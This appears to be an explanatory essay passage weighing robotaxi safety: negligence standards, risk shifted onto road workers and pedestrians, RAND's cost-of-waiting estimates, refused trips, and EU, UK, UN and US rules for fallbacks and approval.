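Courts judge negligence by what happened in the particular case. Koopman and Widen write that "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A driver who runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash is guilty even after 40 years with a spotless record. Koopman and Widen want the law to hold software to the same standard of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible when the software falls short.

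In one of their examples, based on a real crash, a robotaxi turns across the path of an oncoming car that is speeding. Its software assumes that the other car will slow down and turn off, as the lane markings require. When the other car drives straight on, the robotaxi falls back on an emergency stop in that car's path, and the two collide. The speeding driver deserves much of the blame, but the robotaxi could have waited, and its stop may have made matters worse. Under this view, starting a fallback does not excuse the bad decision that made it necessary.

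Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so until the company repairs it, they can all repeat the error that injured the first worker. A defender of the fleet can reply that society convicts negligent drivers without banning everyone else from driving, so the company could pay damages for the ten injuries and keep its cars on the road. That would be a good answer if the error were limited to one car.

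Risk transfer, in which the cars shift danger from some road users to others, would be an objection even if no court found the company negligent. Koopman and Widen imagine that automated cars halve total road deaths but double the deaths of pedestrians. If 15 of every 100 people killed had been pedestrians, pedestrian deaths would rise to 30 while deaths among everyone else fell from 85 to 20. A European Commission ethics report in 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if the total falls.

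The imaginary fleet could make road workers less safe overall, even though they also benefit from it when they ride in cars and cross streets. Suppose it serves a city of a million people, including 1,000 road workers, and all residents share the ordinary risks equally. The fleet then lowers each resident's yearly chance of an ordinary injury by about 0.5 in 1,000. But it raises a road worker's yearly chance of being hit at work from 4 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000, an increase about 12 times as large as that reduction.

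If the same ten injuries occurred among 20,000 workers, each worker would be safer overall. The defence therefore works only if the shifted risk is spread across a large enough group.

### The cost of waiting

The main argument for early deployment is that people die while regulators wait for better cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents estimates by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves for two possible futures in the United States.

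| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until automated cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios, and in all of them early introduction saved more lives in the long term.

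Most of the benefit comes from the assumption that cars on the road improve quickly. If automated cars drove 20% of all miles and stayed only 10% safer than people, they would reduce road deaths by 2%, or about 740 of the 37,000 deaths in 2016. In the early scenario, however, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, partly because wide use gives developers more driving data. RAND cautions that its model only calculates the results of the user's assumptions and does not predict how fast cars will spread or improve.

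A serious crash could also turn the public against the technology and delay it for everyone. Kalra thought the right time to introduce it was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Her husband was then president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, though RAND states that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.

Doctors have since made a similar case. Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a treatment so effective that researchers stop the trial early because giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) describes an open letter in which Jonathan Slotkin, Eric Topol and other health workers urge governments to remove obstacles to deployment.

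The doctors have much better evidence than RAND had in 2017, because Waymo's fleet has had far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) could still answer such arguments by calling the safety benefits speculative, but that answer is now much weaker. However, a drug normally stays the same after its trial, whereas a robotaxi company keeps changing its software and moving to new roads. Koopman points out that an update could undo a positive risk balance.

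RAND and Koopman disagree less than they seem to. In RAND's late scenario, cars are deployed only once they are nearly perfect, which Koopman does not demand. For the imaginary fleet, he could ask the company to repair the fault or keep its cars away from roadworks.

The effect of each remedy on injuries is easy to estimate if human drivers take over the lost miles. Withdrawing the whole fleet would add about ten injuries a week, as many as the fault causes in a year, so a long withdrawal would take many years to prevent as many injuries as it caused. Keeping the cars away from roadworks would prevent the ten injuries to workers each year, but the human drivers replacing them there would cause four. Each 1% of its miles that the fleet lost would add about five injuries a year elsewhere. The restriction would therefore reduce total injuries if the fleet lost less than about 1.2% of its miles,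 and both sides should then support it.

The two standards would disagree if keeping the cars out of the roadworks meant a 5% loss. Someone who counts only total injuries would let the cars continue through. Koopman's objection to risk transfer would still apply, because the extra injuries would fall on workers who had not agreed to accept more danger for other people's benefit.

### Should refused trips count?

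When a robotaxi refuses a trip, the passenger may travel in a more dangerous way instead, and any resulting injury will not appear in the robotaxi's record. Under the safe-failure argument, the refusal counts only as a loss of usefulness.

Suppose people in a city want to travel 100 million miles. A cautious fleet accepts 60% of those miles and injures 0.8 people per million. A bolder fleet accepts 95% and injures 1.1 per million. The next table gives total injuries if people drive the remaining miles themselves, at 2.0 injuries per million, or take the train, at 0.1. All the rates are invented.

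| What people do when the car refuses | Injuries with the cautious fleet | Injuries with the bolder fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Drive themselves | 128.0 | 114.5 |
| Take the train | 52.0 | 105.0 |
| Stay at home | 48.0 | 104.5 |

The cautious fleet's own injury rate is 27% lower, but total injuries are 12% higher if the passengers it refuses drive instead. This risk may be clearest when a passenger has been drinking, since a refusal could put a drunk driver on the road. If the refused passengers take the train, the cautious fleet is a much better choice.

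More availability can increase harm for the same reason. Koopman and Widen warn that robotaxis may attract passengers from public transport, which is far safer than cars with human drivers. Lost fares could worsen bus and train services and push more people onto the road. Cheap robotaxis may also encourage people to travel more. If the fleet halves injuries per mile but people travel twice as many miles, total injuries do not change.

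Availability should therefore count when a government decides where and how widely to allow robotaxis. It is a poor defence of a particular dangerous car, because the company would have to show what its passengers would otherwise do, and assuming that they would all drive drunk could justify almost any car. The national effect is also still tiny. According to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Waymo, Tesla and Zoox have fewer than 4,000 robotaxis in the United States, about one for every 71,000 registered vehicles.

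### What the law requires of a fallback

According to Kröger and Brettin, European Union rules require an automated car to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre if it can no longer drive, reaches the limits of its design domain or gets stuck. If the manufacturer relies on a remote operator, the car must give the operator a view of its interior and surroundings. Under German law, which is more specific about what happens next, the operator checks the manoeuvre that the car proposes for rejoining traffic and approves it or chooses another. If the car requests an alternative, the operator has to suggest one. The rules that Kröger and Brettin reviewed provide no detailed procedure for removing a car if the fault remains.

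Britain's draft principles would require a car to recognise its own limits, to have "appropriate strategies in place to respond" when it might exceed them, and to respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. The consultation document opposes safety gains at the expense of any group of road users, but the draft principle rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in a group's risk. The company behind the imaginary fleet could argue that six extra injuries among road workers are not disproportionate when there are 500 fewer injuries overall. The draft also leaves handovers to other parts of the law, and as of June 2026 the department had not yet consulted on the details of authorisation.

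The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its global rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of them, numbered 185 in documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs, sets conditions for approving cars, buses, trucks and some lighter vehicles. The Department for Transport expected that rule to take effect in early 2027. The forum amended the fallback requirements shortly before the vote.

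The regulation combines several of the standards above. The draft that the department quotes requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", and manufacturers must also present a safety case and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Regulation 157 already has detailed rules for handovers in automated lane keeping systems. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the new framework in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as a beginning, not "the definitive validation" of the technology.

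A parallel UN text, the Global Technical Regulation, gives countries outside the UN approval system a model for their own laws. In January 2026, the United States announced that it would publish the draft for public comment, and China described a national regulation with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The United States does not require federal approval before a car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mainly cover conventional equipment. They assess their automated driving systems voluntarily. As of May 2026, Congress was still debating federal rules for automated vehicles, though states such as California have their own.

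NHTSA can act afterwards if it finds a defect "posing an unreasonable risk to safety". Koopman and Widen note that the agency has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall balance of risks in deciding this. The imaginary fleet could therefore operate until its collisions with road workers formed a recognisable pattern, and then face a recall even though it had halved injuries. Waymo's school bus recall, for example, came despite a good overall record.
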